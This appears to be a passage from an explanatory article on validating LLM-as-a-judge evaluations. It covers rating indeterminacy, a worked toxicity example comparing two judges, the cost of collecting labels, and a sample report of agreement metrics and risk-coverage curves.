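Each vote still comes from a person who had to pick one label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rater may find several labels reasonable, and that people and models may pick different ones when forced to choose. It proposes letting raters mark every label they would accept.

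Forced choices can rank the wrong judge first. In an invented example, people and two judges rate 100 replies as toxic or not toxic. Seventy are clear cases. On the other 30, people would accept either label but choose "not toxic" when they must pick one. Judge A would also accept either label but picks "toxic" when forced. Judge B accepts only "not toxic".

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 70 clear replies | 68 | 60 |
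| Matches on the 30 borderline replies, one label each | 0 | 30 |
| Matches on the 30 borderline replies, all acceptable labels | 30 | 0 |
| Total, one label each | 68% | 90% |
| Total, all acceptable labels | 98% | 60% |

Judge A is much better than judge B for a team that wants to hide anything people might reasonably call toxic, but the team would have chosen judge B if it had relied on single labels.

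Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that judges selected using the usual single-label agreement measures performed up to 31% worse than those selected using sets of acceptable labels. They scored performance on practical uses, such as deciding which outputs to suppress or estimating how common a property is. The existing datasets held only single labels from people, so the researchers simulated which other labels people would have accepted, under a range of assumptions. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how much worse the selected judges can be when people must choose a single label, and the typical loss could be smaller.

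All these scores are hard to interpret and expensive to collect. Most people understand "the judge matched the expert on 75% of items", but they need practice to interpret a divergence of 0.24. The scores also require several labels per item. Five labels each for 200 items cost about as much as one label each for 1,000, and three raters can only produce vote shares in steps of a third.

Evaluators can address the first complaint by reporting exact match beside the other score, which takes no extra work. The second is less serious because many evaluators already collect several labels per item and keep only the majority label. Those who don't can collect extra labels on a subset. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, 100 items with both a single label and a set of acceptable labels were enough to correct the rest almost as well as complete data. Clearly defining a "maybe" or "tie" option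 before rating starts can also remove much of the ambiguity. If only one person has labeled each item, none of these scores will help, but the evaluator can still report the retained and excluded sets separately.

### A filled-in report

A full report on the two-group example fits in two small tables. The last column of the first table covers the items that a filter on the model's confidence alone would keep, because a system without annotators could not apply the joint filter.

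| | All items | Both confident (retained) | At least one unsure (excluded) | Model confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 522 | 478 | 660 |
| Share of all items | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Exact match | 75.1% | 87.8% | 61.2% | 83.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 72–78% | 85–91% | 57–66% | 81–86% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Not ordered | Not ordered | Not ordered | Not ordered |

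| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filter | Keep an item if the judge and the person both marked it confident |
| How the threshold was set | Fixed before anyone compared the labels |
| Reference label | One person's label per item |
| Excluded items with human labels | All 478 |

The row for weighted kappa is empty because the example's two labels are unordered. With an ordered scale, the row would show whether weighted kappa and exact match moved in opposite directions, as they did in the earlier example, where answers were rated from 1 to 5.

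An evaluator who audited only 100 of the excluded items would enter 61% for the excluded set, with an interval of 51% to 71%, and mark the overall figure as a weighted estimate. If the evaluator chose the threshold from the data, the entry should give the labeled sample used to choose it and the separate sample used to test it. If the evaluator chose it using a guarantee like the one in *Trust or Escalate*, the entry should instead give the target and error tolerance.

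If no one has chosen a threshold, the evaluator can publish the whole risk-coverage curve. Matton and colleagues published curves for their three best methods. One method had the lowest error at coverages from 20% to 75%, and another had the lowest above about 80%. A clinic that can send many images to a specialist would choose the first method, while a clinic that needs nearly every image graded automatically would choose the second.
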